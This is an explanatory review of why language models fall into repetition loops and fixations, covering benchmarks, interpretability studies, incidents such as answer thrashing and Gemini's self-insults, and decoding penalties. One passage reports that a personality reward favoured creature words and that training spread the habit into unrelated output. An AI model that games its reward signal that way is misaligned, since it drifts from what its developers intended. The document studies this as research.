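Duan and colleagues created LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 problems that tend to cause loops. Xu, Wu and colleagues gave the same name to the prompts in their LoopGuard tests. Duan and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate 100 problems for each of seven tasks. Three tasks are long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method for approximating roots. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, path planning, logical paradoxes and puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, which require keeping track of many possibilities. The prompt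 includes an instruction to write out every step.

A numerical loop repeats digits for more than 500 tokens, and a statement loop repeats one or more sentences. The table gives the share of problems on which selected models looped. Duan and colleagues ran the first seven models themselves at a temperature of 0.6. They used the last three, including the proprietary Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, through online services, with reasoning on and default settings.

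| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 17.9% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
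| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 18.6% | 4.9% | 23.4% |

These rates are high because Duan and colleagues chose tasks that cause loops. On 200 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, no model looped more than 7.5% of the time at the same settings. The last three models date from 2025, so their successors may behave differently.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct were trained from the same base model. They have similar rates of numerical loops, but only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the reasoning model, has statement loops. This fits the learning-error account, since a model trained on reasoning traces learns to restate and recheck, and these steps are easy to repeat.

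Numerical loops have a different trigger. Some calculations produce long runs of the same digits, which soon fill the recent context and make more of the same likely. This can happen in any language model. Some of the loops may also be correct answers. The benchmark has a 500-digit limit, but one published example asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999. A model that writes one digit per token would exceed the 500-token limit by correctly writing 700 zeros after the decimal point. If the benchmark contains many such problems, its numerical loop rates are too high.

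### What comes before a statement loop

Statement loops usually begin when a model is stuck on a problem but keeps trying. It repeats sentences such as "Wait, maybe I misread the problem" and "This is getting too complicated". The wording varies at first, so the loop is semantic before it becomes verbatim.

Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping and 50 non-looping outputs, focusing on sentence openers such as "But", "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively". Entropy tends to be high at these words because the text could continue in several ways. They were most frequent, and received the largest share of attention, just before verbatim repetition began. A statement loop therefore tends to start where the model is uncertain, even though its predictions become almost certain once the loop begins.

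Duan and colleagues conclude that these words drive the loop by drawing attention away from the rest of the reasoning. The evidence doesn't establish this, because an impasse could cause both the hesitation and the loop. In Nemotron-4B, for example, *Know When to Stop* found "alternatively" more than four times as often in incorrect traces as in correct ones, which suggests that the word is a general sign of difficulty. A better test would be to block these words on the same problems and measure whether loops become rarer. The words could still contribute to loops, since "Wait" often introduces rechecking that is easy to repeat.

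### Whether larger models loop less

Duan and colleagues report no significant relationship between looping and model size, which appears to conflict with Pipis and colleagues. But in the table from Duan and colleagues, statement loops become rarer with size in both model families, falling from 45% to 36% in DeepSeek and from 10% to 4% in Qwen3. At a temperature of 0.1, they also fall between the smallest and middle models, but no further. Numerical loops in Qwen3 rise with size, from 19% to 26%, which hides the improvement when the two kinds are added together. Competition problems seldom ask for hundreds of digits, so the loops counted on AIME are probably mostly in the reasoning text.

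Comparing models from different families also hides the effect of size. Duan and colleagues' example of a stable small model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, looped on 15% of the problems, compared with 50% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Similarly, in the AIME results, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped less often than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, at 30% against 37%. These cases show that training strongly affects looping, but size can still make a difference between models with similar training.

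The two groups also generated text differently. Pipis and colleagues' headline rates come from greedy decoding without a repetition penalty, which would make tokens less likely once they have appeared. Duan and colleagues used a mild penalty and some randomness throughout, both of which can hide differences in how readily models loop. Their AIME test had only 30 problems, so each problem changed a model's rate by 3.3 percentage points. That is too coarse to show a trend when most models looped on three problems or fewer.

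More recent measurements support the idea that larger models loop less. Wolf and colleagues examined failed attempts at the 2025 AIME problems by three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models. They counted an attempt as looping if the model kept resuming from a step it had already rejected, whether or not the text repeated word for word. With greedy decoding, 83% of the 1.5B model's failed attempts looped, compared with 52% for the 7B and 44% for the 14B. The decline is more convincing because larger models usually fail on fewer and harder problems, which should make their failures more likely to loop.

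The widest comparison comes from *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models. All six models had nearly the same training data and answered the same 3,061 prompts, mainly in mathematics, coding and chat. The table shows how often they looped after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The rates are averages over temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The last two models use only some of their parameters for each token.

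| Parameters | Active per token | Looping answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | all | 31.1% |
| 3.7B | all | 15.9% |
| 7B | all | 14.1% |
| 32B | all | 6.5% |
| 36B | 4B | 9.9% |
| 375B | 23B | 5.4% |

Looping falls steadily with size among the four models that use all their parameters at once. The 36B model loops more than the slightly smaller 32B one, perhaps because it uses only 4 billion parameters at a time. The smallest model has a different tokenizer and represents word order differently, so size may not fully explain the gap between it and the others.

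Fine-tuning made looping more common in all six models. The smallest model's rate rose from 16.5% just before this stage to 31.1% after it, and the largest model's from 3.9% to 5.4%. Learning errors could explain the increase if the example answers contained reasoning that the models could only partly learn, but *Jais 3* doesn't test this. Later training greatly reduced the rates. Pipis and colleagues suspect that a model of any size may loop if a problem is hard enough.

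## Getting stuck on a topic, a wrong answer or self-criticism

A model can keep returning to one topic, answer or tone without repeating any sentence word for word. The text already in the context may be the cause, since a page about cooking makes more text about cooking likely. The model may also have an internal bias that would lead it to the same topic, answer or tone in a fresh context. Deleting the earlier text therefore helps only if that text is causing the fixation.

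The earlier two-option example, in which a model either repeats a sentence or writes something new, can include both causes. Let the logit gap in favour of returning be

$$g = b + rn$$

where $b$ is the standing bias, $n$ is the number of earlier returns in the context and $r$ is how much each of them adds. At a temperature of 1, a model with $b=2$ and $r=0$ returns with probability 0.88. A model with $b=-2$ and $r=1$ reaches the same probability after four returns. If someone deletes those four returns, the model with the strong bias stays at 0.88 and the other falls to 0.12. Researchers can therefore separate the causes by removing the text, or by giving the same text to a model without the bias.

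### Steering a model off topic

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind with a bias they added themselves. They asked five models to explain things like how to calculate a probability, and steered them towards an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. They set the steering strength for each feature so that a model's first attempt at an answer scored 30 out of 100 on average. Without steering, the models averaged about 90. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the attempts and counted a new one wherever the steered model openly started again.

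In one response, Llama-3.3-70B was steered towards body positions while answering the probability question, and it began by discussing standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to Snell's law from optics. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in only 3.8% of 4,877 responses, and each of the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 responses without steering.

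The first few hundred words of a steered response contain a lot of off-topic text, so either that text or the steering could keep the model off topic. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of responses that had recovered and gave them to Llama-3.3-70B as the start of its own answer, with steering switched off. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in a matched test with steering on. About 95% of the unsteered restarts succeeded, against about 50% of the steered ones. The model can therefore restart after reading off-topic text, without detecting the steering itself, and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

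It is less clear how strongly the off-topic text kept the unsteered model from returning to the question. At least 86% of its continuations contained no explicit restart, but the model may have drifted back to the question in some of these without saying so.

The other control tested whether on-topic text can hold a model on topic while the steering continues. For 447 recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of three kinds of steered text, using a separate scale:

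- Steered text with nothing before it scored 8.7.
- Steered text that followed an on-topic passage, written without steering and as long as the recovered part of the original response, scored 30.4.
- The text that the steered model had written after its own restart scored 54.5.

On-topic text thus weakens a bias that is still operating, but it accounts for only about half of the improvement after a restart. To explain the rest, McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may be better context than a generic passage, or that restarting may activate other internal mechanisms. Selection probably explains some of it too. They define a recovery as a restart whose last attempt scored higher than the first, so the text after a restart was selected for having gone well, while the continuations of the on-topic passage were not.

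They also looked for features involved in restarting. They compared Llama-3.3-70B's activations on 38 questions with the right answers and on the same questions with the answers shuffled, and found 26 features that differed. The table shows the effect of switching these features off during steering, and of adding a prompt that told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic.

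| Llama-3.3-70B with steering on | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 features off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Self-monitoring prompt | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Switching off random features with similar activity slightly raised the recovery rate, to 4.2%, so the reduction is specific to the 26 features. Switching off the 26 also reduced recoveries by 30% to 45% on 20 new questions. But about three quarters of the restarts still occurred, and roughly half of the 26 features are more active on on-topic text than on off-topic text. The features therefore contribute to recovery, but together they are not a simple off-topic detector.

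The prompt made restarts four times as common, but still only about half of them succeeded. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction similarly increased restarts without raising their success rate. A standing bias would produce this pattern, because after the model writes "wait, that's not right", the steering pushes just as hard on the next token. Steering can even cause verbatim loops. At higher strengths, the outputs degraded into repetition even though McKenzie and colleagues used a repetition penalty.

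### A memorised answer that keeps coming back

Training can unintentionally leave a bias of this kind in a model. Anthropic describes a case in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's testing and behaviour. During training, the model sometimes switched back and forth between two answers to the same problem, which Anthropic calls answer thrashing.

In the published transcript, the model has to find the area of a triangle, $S$, and reaches the equation $-\frac{1}{2}S = -12$. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives 24, but the model writes 48. It checks the multiplication, gets 24, and still writes 48 as its final answer. It then writes "I keep writing 48 by accident", corrects itself and writes 48 again. After several more failed corrections, it suggests that a demon has possessed it. At the end, it works through the equation once more and concludes that $S = 24$, but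 puts 48 in the answer box.

The cause was a wrong label in the training data, which listed 48 as the answer to this problem, so training had rewarded the model for writing it. Anthropic's researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, to trace the answer back to a feature that promotes "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem. They also applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, to a token in the problem statement. One of its descriptions included "the standard answer is 48".

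This is good evidence for a standing bias, because the model preferred 48 before it had written anything. The bias also explains why correct reasoning didn't help. The reasoning produced 24 each time, but the memorised link between the problem and 48 remained whenever the model had to state an answer. Self-reinforcement may have made the error worse, since the context soon contained many statements that the answer was 48. Giving the model its own correct derivation without those statements would show how much they contributed.

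Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview attributes thrashing more broadly to memorised sequences. This model also thrashed on variable names in code, where no wrong answer label was involved. In one example, it tried to write "UseDefaultIfEmpty" and kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, around 70% less often than in those of Opus 4.6, and doesn't expect an appreciable rate in real use. Mythos Preview usually recovered in time to give the user the right answer, but it sometimes gave up and returned an empty result.

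Both models wrote as if they were upset, and Anthropic found matching activity inside them. In 40 examples from Mythos Preview, activity along directions associated with words like "stubborn" and "outraged" rose at the first wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing and returned to normal when the model recovered. This timing is at least as consistent with the activity being a reaction to the errors as with it causing them. In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, but these included many long chains of thought that expressed no distress, so the feature is a poor indicator of thrashing.

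### Answers the model can't reach

In answer thrashing, a model keeps returning to one wrong answer. When a model tries to produce something that doesn't exist, it can instead give a different wrong answer each time. The best-known example is the seahorse emoji. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has never included one, but in 2025 several chatbots said that it did. In one reply posted online, GPT-5 offered a unicorn, a dragon, a shrimp, a horse and a jellyfish, and rejected nearly every one right after writing it.

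Theia Vogel's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) investigated this with the logit lens, a technique that applies a model's final output step to the vectors in its earlier layers to see which tokens they would produce. According to Brian Huang, quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, to write an emoji, a model has to build a vector close to the one for that emoji's token. For a seahorse emoji, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji", but no token matches.

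A toy version with three components, for horse, sea and emoji, shows what happens next. The model builds the vector (1, 1, 1), and each token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the token's own:

| Token | Vector | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Horse emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Fish emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| The word "horse" | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |

The best available tokens are the horse and fish emojis, so the model writes one of them. It can detect the mistake once the wrong emoji is part of its input. But detecting that a horse is wrong doesn't establish that no emoji would be right, so the model builds the same vector again and writes another similar but wrong emoji.

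The false belief that a seahorse emoji exists sustains this fixation. Vogel, quoted in *LLMs and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that models may have picked it up from the many people who share it, or inferred it from the other sea animals in Unicode. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018. Models without the belief don't get stuck. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reported that Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly while ChatGPT was still producing one emoji after another. The earlier attempts may help sustain the pattern of trying and correcting, but the model isn't copying them, since it keeps choosing different emoji.

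Doom looping in Gemma 4 looks like a related problem, in which the right answer exists but the model can't recall it. Lazaridis and colleagues ran long-budget tests on three difficult lists and found that a repetition penalty of 1.15 changed how the two larger models failed, even without edits to their weights. Each row of the table covers 48 runs.

| Model | Penalty | Tight loop | Soft loop | Still correcting at the limit | Finished |
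|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B | None | 17 | 0 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B | 1.15 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 29 |
| 31B | None | 24 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B | 1.15 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 18 |

The penalty doubled the number of finished runs in the 26B model. In the 31B model, it eliminated most tight loops, but only two more runs finished because soft loops and endless self-correction became more common. Weight edits that stop loops in shorter answers had a similar effect at these budgets. They cut the 31B model's tight loops from 24 to 10 but raised endless self-correction from 6 runs to 26. This suggests that copying earlier text wasn't what kept the model on an episode title, since the model should then have moved on more often when copying was made harder.

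Lazaridis and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that the model is missing a fact that neither a penalty nor an edit can supply. A direct test would be to put the episode titles in the prompt and see whether the self-correction stops. The smaller models, E2B and E4B, finished at least 46 of 48 runs in every long-budget setting, though their lists weren't necessarily correct. They may be less likely to correct what they have written.

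A model can also keep failing because of something outside it. Mythos Preview once had to answer a simple question using a command-line tool that returned no output. It made 847 attempts, including increasingly exotic ones like writing the output into file names, and added code comments such as "This is getting desperate". It began drafting an apology for being unable to answer only near the end. Activity in a direction associated with frustration peaked within the first dozen failures, while activity in a direction associated with desperation rose gradually. The tool was broken on every attempt, so neither copying nor a bias towards a particular answer is needed to explain the run.

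### "I am a disgrace"

Between June and early August 2025, users of Google's Gemini reported that it insulted itself while working on their tasks, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*. In the most widely reported case, Gemini was failing to fix a programming bug and called itself a disgrace to its profession, then to its family, its species, the planet, the universe and all possible and impossible universes. It then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times, according to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic*.

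Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, responded on 7 August 2025 that this was an "annoying infinite looping bug" and that the company was working on a fix. Google DeepMind told Ars Technica that the problem affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that it had already released updates to reduce it (*Google Gemini struggles to write code*, 2025). Neither statement explains the cause. "Looping bug" could mean a software fault, a tendency the model learned, or only the visible symptom.

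Gemini listed the things it had disgraced by repeating one sentence with different endings, then dropped the endings and repeated the sentence verbatim. Loops in reasoning models often go from varied wording to exact copies in the same way, so self-reinforcement is a plausible reason for the last 80 or so repeats. Self-reinforcement doesn't explain why a model that can't fix a bug starts to insult itself.

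In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) provide better evidence on that question, using Google's open Gemma models. They gave models tasks such as impossible number puzzles, repeatedly told them their answers were wrong, and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. Gemma 3 27B's average frustration rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth, and more than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached a rating of 5 or above. Gemini also scored high, but never collapsed into incoherent text as Gemma sometimes did. Every other model scored 5 or above in less than 1% of cases.

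Either the user's rejections or the model's apologies could have caused the rise over eight turns, since both accumulate in the context. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that frustrated text leads to more frustrated text. To test this, Soligo and colleagues also gave different models the same opening text to continue. They took 20 of Gemma's frustrated responses, cut them off at chosen points, and had another model paraphrase the remaining text to make its style less distinctive.

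Instruction-tuned Gemma reached a rating of 5 or more in 6% of continuations when the text was cut after 20 tokens, before any emotional language. The base version of Gemma, which has only learned to predict text, did so in 2%, and the instruction-tuned versions of two other model families, Qwen and OLMo, never did. All the models continued the same text, so the difference must come from the models. The base models from the three families behaved fairly similarly, which suggests that Gemma acquired much of this tendency in the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

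Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma to favour calm responses over frustrated ones, using 280 pairs of responses to number puzzles. Across their main tests, the share of responses rated 5 or above fell from 35% to 0.3%. But the trained model could still get stuck if the text already expressed enough desperation. When it continued paraphrased responses that were rated at least 7 and cut off 200 tokens before the end, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. This share was lower than the original Gemma's and about the same as the base model's, and no model recovered reliably.

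The two percentages come from different tests, but the gap is large enough to matter. In terms of the formula above, training greatly lowered the bias $b$, but enough earlier text could still make the model continue the pattern. An internal tendency therefore seems necessary to start a fixation on self-criticism, though desperate text can keep one going in models that would rarely have started it. Exact copying probably explains only part of this, because more despair is a reasonable continuation of a despairing passage for any model that has learned to predict text.

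The comparison with Gemini is indirect. Its weights aren't public, so Soligo and colleagues couldn't run the continuation tests on a base version or try the same training. They call the two families parallel because the models behave alike, but the 2025 incidents may have had another cause.

### Goblins in separate conversations

Some habits don't depend on earlier text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and it rose again with GPT-5.4. An answer might mention only one goblin, but the word kept appearing in unrelated conversations.

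ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins can't come from its answers in earlier conversations, because each new conversation starts without them in the context. OpenAI traced the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style usually gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

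OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training creature words became more common without that prompt by nearly the same proportion as with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful answer that happens to contain a goblin, the model writes more answers like it, and some of these become examples for later training. It found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with others that mention raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The model's output becomes its input, as in a loop within one answer, but here it passes through the training data and changes the weights.

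The goblin habit is therefore not a fixation in the sense used here, which requires persistence within one generation or conversation. But the habit can combine with fixation. Full-duplex speech models used the word "purple" more often after researchers inserted it into their conversations, so one mention of goblins might well make another more likely in the same chat. OpenAI's figures don't separate these repeats from first mentions.

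The two also need different remedies, because starting a new conversation removes text that was sustaining a fixation but leaves a trained habit intact. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees noticed the goblins again as soon as they tested it in Codex, the company's coding tool. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction about the creatures to the prompt that Codex sends with every task.

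## Sampling settings, penalties and early restarts

Some remedies leave the model unchanged and instead alter how the program picks a token from the model's scores, or detect a loop and interrupt it. The formula for the logit gap, $g = b + rn$, helps compare them. Temperature changes how much a given gap matters, penalties reduce the gap, and deleting repeated text lowers $n$, the number of earlier returns. None of these methods corrects what the model learned in training, so a model that can't find the next step in a proof still can't find it afterwards.

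### Temperature

Raising the temperature makes every token other than the repeated one more likely at each step, and one different token may be enough to end a loop. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the repeated one's logit is higher by 10. The other token's probability is about 1 in 22,000 at $T=1$, 1 in 790 at $T=1.5$ and 1 in 150 at $T=2$. The earlier copies stay in the context, however, and favour repetition as strongly as before.

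Pipis and colleagues found that every open reasoning model they tested looped less as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. At the higher temperatures, the OpenThinker3 models largely stopped looping but still wrote substantially longer answers than their teacher, QwQ-32B.

The earlier example of a hard proof step helps explain the extra length. The teacher takes the right step with probability 0.7 and the student with only 0.14. If every wrong choice leads back to the same point, the teacher needs 1.4 tries on average and the student about 7. Even an infinite temperature would only reduce the student's average to 6, because it would make all six options (the five candidate steps and going back) equally likely.

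Pipis and colleagues saw the same limit in their graph experiments, and so call temperature a stopgap. On the graph with one hard step, a higher temperature greatly reduced the jumps back to the start, but the model still found the goal only about as often as by guessing. When the model's errors were small and favoured the same path each time, its walks at high temperature were almost as short as the teacher's.

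Adjusting the temperature also works better on some loops than on others. Duan and colleagues ran LoopBench, their set of loop-prone problems, at three temperatures. The table shows the percentage of problems on which selected models repeated digits (numerical loops) or sentences (statement loops).

| Model | Numerical, T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 | Statement, T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
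| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 61.4 | 44.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.4 | 26.4 | 18.0 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 44.6 | 13.7 | 21.4 | 17.6 | 8.7 | 3.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 19.7 | 27.8 | 38.9 | 33.4 | 13.4 | 9.0 |

Statement loops become rare at $T=1$ in most of these models, but numerical loops remain common, and in Phi-4-reasoning they nearly double. A run that no longer gets stuck on a sentence may get stuck later in a long calculation instead. Some numerical loops may also be correct strings of digits, which a sensible temperature shouldn't disrupt. The comparison doesn't isolate temperature, because Duan and colleagues also let the model choose from more tokens at higher temperatures.

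Randomness can shorten a loop as well as prevent one. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) split reasoning traces into paragraphs and counted a paragraph as redundant if a separate model judged its meaning almost identical to that of an earlier one. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to the 2025 AIME problems, 82% of the paragraphs after the first redundant run were also redundant with greedy decoding, compared with 14% at $T=0.6$. For the 1.5B model on graduate-level science questions, the share fell only from 97% to 94%.

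A model may also keep returning to the same idea after it stops repeating the same words. Wolf and colleagues counted any return to a rejected step as a loop, however it was worded. They found that replacing greedy decoding with top-p sampling reduced the share of failed attempts that looped from 83% to 48% in a 1.5B model and from 52% to 38% in a 7B model.

### Truncation

Most programs also discard unlikely tokens before they sample. A vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, and a high temperature can give the worst of them a considerable share of the probability between them. There are three common rules:

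- Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens.
- Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$.
- Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

Truncation makes higher temperatures usable, but it can also remove every token that would end a loop. The next table shows the chance of drawing an alternative to the repeated token under each rule, assuming there is only one alternative.

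| Probability of the repeated token | Top-k, k = 40 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, fraction 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Once the repeated token's probability exceeds 0.9, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 always picks that token, as greedy decoding would. If this is true for every token in the repeated phrase, the loop can end only if something changes the probabilities. This is probably why top-p sampling and greedy decoding produced nearly the same text after several rounds of a copying prompt.

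The order of temperature and top-p filtering also matters. If the program applies a temperature of 1.5 first, a probability of 0.95 falls to about 0.88, so top-p sampling keeps the competing token. Some programs filter first, which removes the competing token before the temperature is applied, so the temperature has no effect.

### The repetition penalty

A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard rule, which changes the logit $z$ of a used token to

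$$z' = \begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z > 0 \\ z\,\theta & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

with $\theta$ typically between 1.1 and 1.3. The guide describes both cases as pushing the logit towards zero, which is wrong for negative logits. At $\theta = 1.3$, a logit of −2 becomes −2.6. Both cases make the token less likely.

The penalty can't tell whether a used token is correct. Suppose the correct next token has a logit of 10 but has appeared before, while an unused rival has 8.5:

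| θ | Correct token | Rival | Probability of the correct token at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10.00 | 8.50 | 82% |
| 1.15 | 8.70 | 8.50 | 55% |
| 1.30 | 7.69 | 8.50 | 31% |

Greedy decoding still picks the correct token at $\theta = 1.15$, but not at 1.30. The effect also depends on the absolute values of a model's logits. Subtracting 10 from every logit would leave the original probabilities unchanged, but the correct token's logit would become 0, which the penalty does not change. The same value of $\theta$ can therefore have a much stronger effect in one model than in another.

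Lazaridis and colleagues saw this difference between two Gemma 4 models. They asked for a long Rust program that needs the same commands many times, and generated 30 samples from each model at each setting. All the samples passed at $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = 1.15$. At $\theta = 1.30$, the 31B model's samples still all passed, but 22 of the smaller E4B model's samples ran to the length limit, and at least 20 of those contained corrupted code. For instance, after using the real command `writeln!`, the E4B model began to write `writable!`, which doesn't exist.

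The same penalty turned the refusal "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the 31B model scores the correct tokens above the alternatives by a wider margin. This would fit the worked example, but they didn't measure the margins. Since they tested only one programming task, a penalty of 1.15 could still damage other kinds of text.

Mild penalties often fail to stop loops. Duan and colleagues applied $\theta = 1.1$ in all their tests of open models, and in one of them DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still looped on 62% of problems. The penalty does not depend on how often a token has appeared, so unless the token's logit changes, it is the same after fifty copies as after one. If each copy strengthens the model's preference for repeating, that preference can start out weaker than the penalty and later exceed it. The plausible alternatives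 may also all consist of tokens already used, in which case the penalty lowers their logits too.

### Counting each use

OpenAI's interface offers two simpler penalties, which the guide writes as

$$z' = z - \alpha \cdot \text{count} - \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{count} > 0]$$

Here $\beta$ is the presence penalty, a flat deduction for any token that has appeared, and $\alpha$ is the frequency penalty, a deduction for each appearance. The frequency penalty grows without limit while self-reinforcement levels off, so the penalty eventually overcomes any loop, though this can take a long time. When Chen and Wang applied a frequency penalty to the whole text, loops in Qwen3-8B still locked temporarily, in one case as late as the 86th repetition.

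Because the penalty grows without limit, it also suppresses tokens that every long text needs. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a comma that has appeared 400 times loses 120 logits, which effectively bans it. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) report in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that QwQ-32B, at this setting with greedy decoding, repeated one token until its penalty became too high, then switched to repeating another.

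Xie and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at a temperature of 0.6 and measured how the three penalties affected its accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).

| Penalty | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 90.8% | 37.9% | 43.4% |
| Repetition | 86.1% | 87.2% | 25.8% | 49.5% |
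| Presence | 89.6% | 89.8% | 41.7% | 48.5% |
| Frequency | 78.5% | 43.8% | 13.3% | 36.9% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that all three penalties are too volatile to use. The table supports this for the frequency penalty, and for the repetition penalty on competition problems. But the presence penalty lowered no score by more than one point and raised two of the four. They don't report how much it reduced repetition, so the scores may have held up only because the penalty had little effect on the output.

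### Penalising repeated sequences

A loop repeats a sequence, whereas ordinary text mostly reuses single tokens. A more selective penalty can therefore depend on whether a token would continue an earlier sequence.

The strictest version is n-gram blocking, which forbids any token that would complete a run of $n$ tokens already in the text. With $n=3$ and one token per word, a model that has written "New York City" can never write that phrase again. Blocking makes long verbatim loops impossible, but it also prevents repeated choruses, quotations and lines of code. A model can still paraphrase the same idea indefinitely.

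DRY, the setting that made models fail most verbatim copying tasks, uses a penalty that grows with the length of the repeat. If a token would extend a repeat of $\ell$ tokens, its logit falls by

$$m \cdot c^{\,\ell - a}$$

provided $\ell$ is at least the allowed length $a$. With the common values $m=0.8$, $c=1.75$ and $a=2$, the reduction is 0.8 for a two-token repeat, 4.3 for five tokens and about 70 for ten. Few loops can withstand a penalty of 70 logits, and neither can a chorus that the user asked for.

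DRY can still miss loops made of short lines. No penalty was active when the model wrote the list that collapsed onto "Volans". The entry number changed on every line, so the longest match just before the name was often only the full stop after the number. DRY would not have penalised such a short match, although this was the point where the model could have chosen another name. DRY also usually restarts matching after a line break, to protect lists and dialogue, which limits the penalty on any loop of short lines.

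Chen and Wang tested a variant called DRY-C, which also counts repeats. When they set the threshold for this count at 4 or lower, no loop reached the length limit in either of two models. At 6 and 8, a few did. A threshold can spare a few intended copies, but the count is the same whether a user requested the repeats or the model is stuck in a loop.

Ginart and colleagues base their penalty on data compression. Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind formats such as zip, replaces a repeated passage with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. Their program works out how many bits each possible next token would add to the compressed text, multiplies that number by 0.15 and adds the result to the token's logit. Predictable repetition costs few bits, so it gains little or nothing. With base-2 logarithms, the number of bits depends on the previous 512 tokens:

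- A token that doesn't occur among them adds about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000.
- A token that last occurred $\delta$ tokens earlier adds $\log_2 \delta$ bits, or 6.6 if $\delta$ is 100.
- A token that extends a repeat of length $l$ at distance $d$ adds $\log_2\left(1 + \frac{d-l-1}{ld}\right) - 1$ bits, which is always between −1 and 0.

Once multiplied by 0.15, the adjustment raises a completely new token by up to 2.7 logits relative to one that continues a loop. The program uses only the tokens inside the window, so a comma doesn't become steadily less likely over a long answer.

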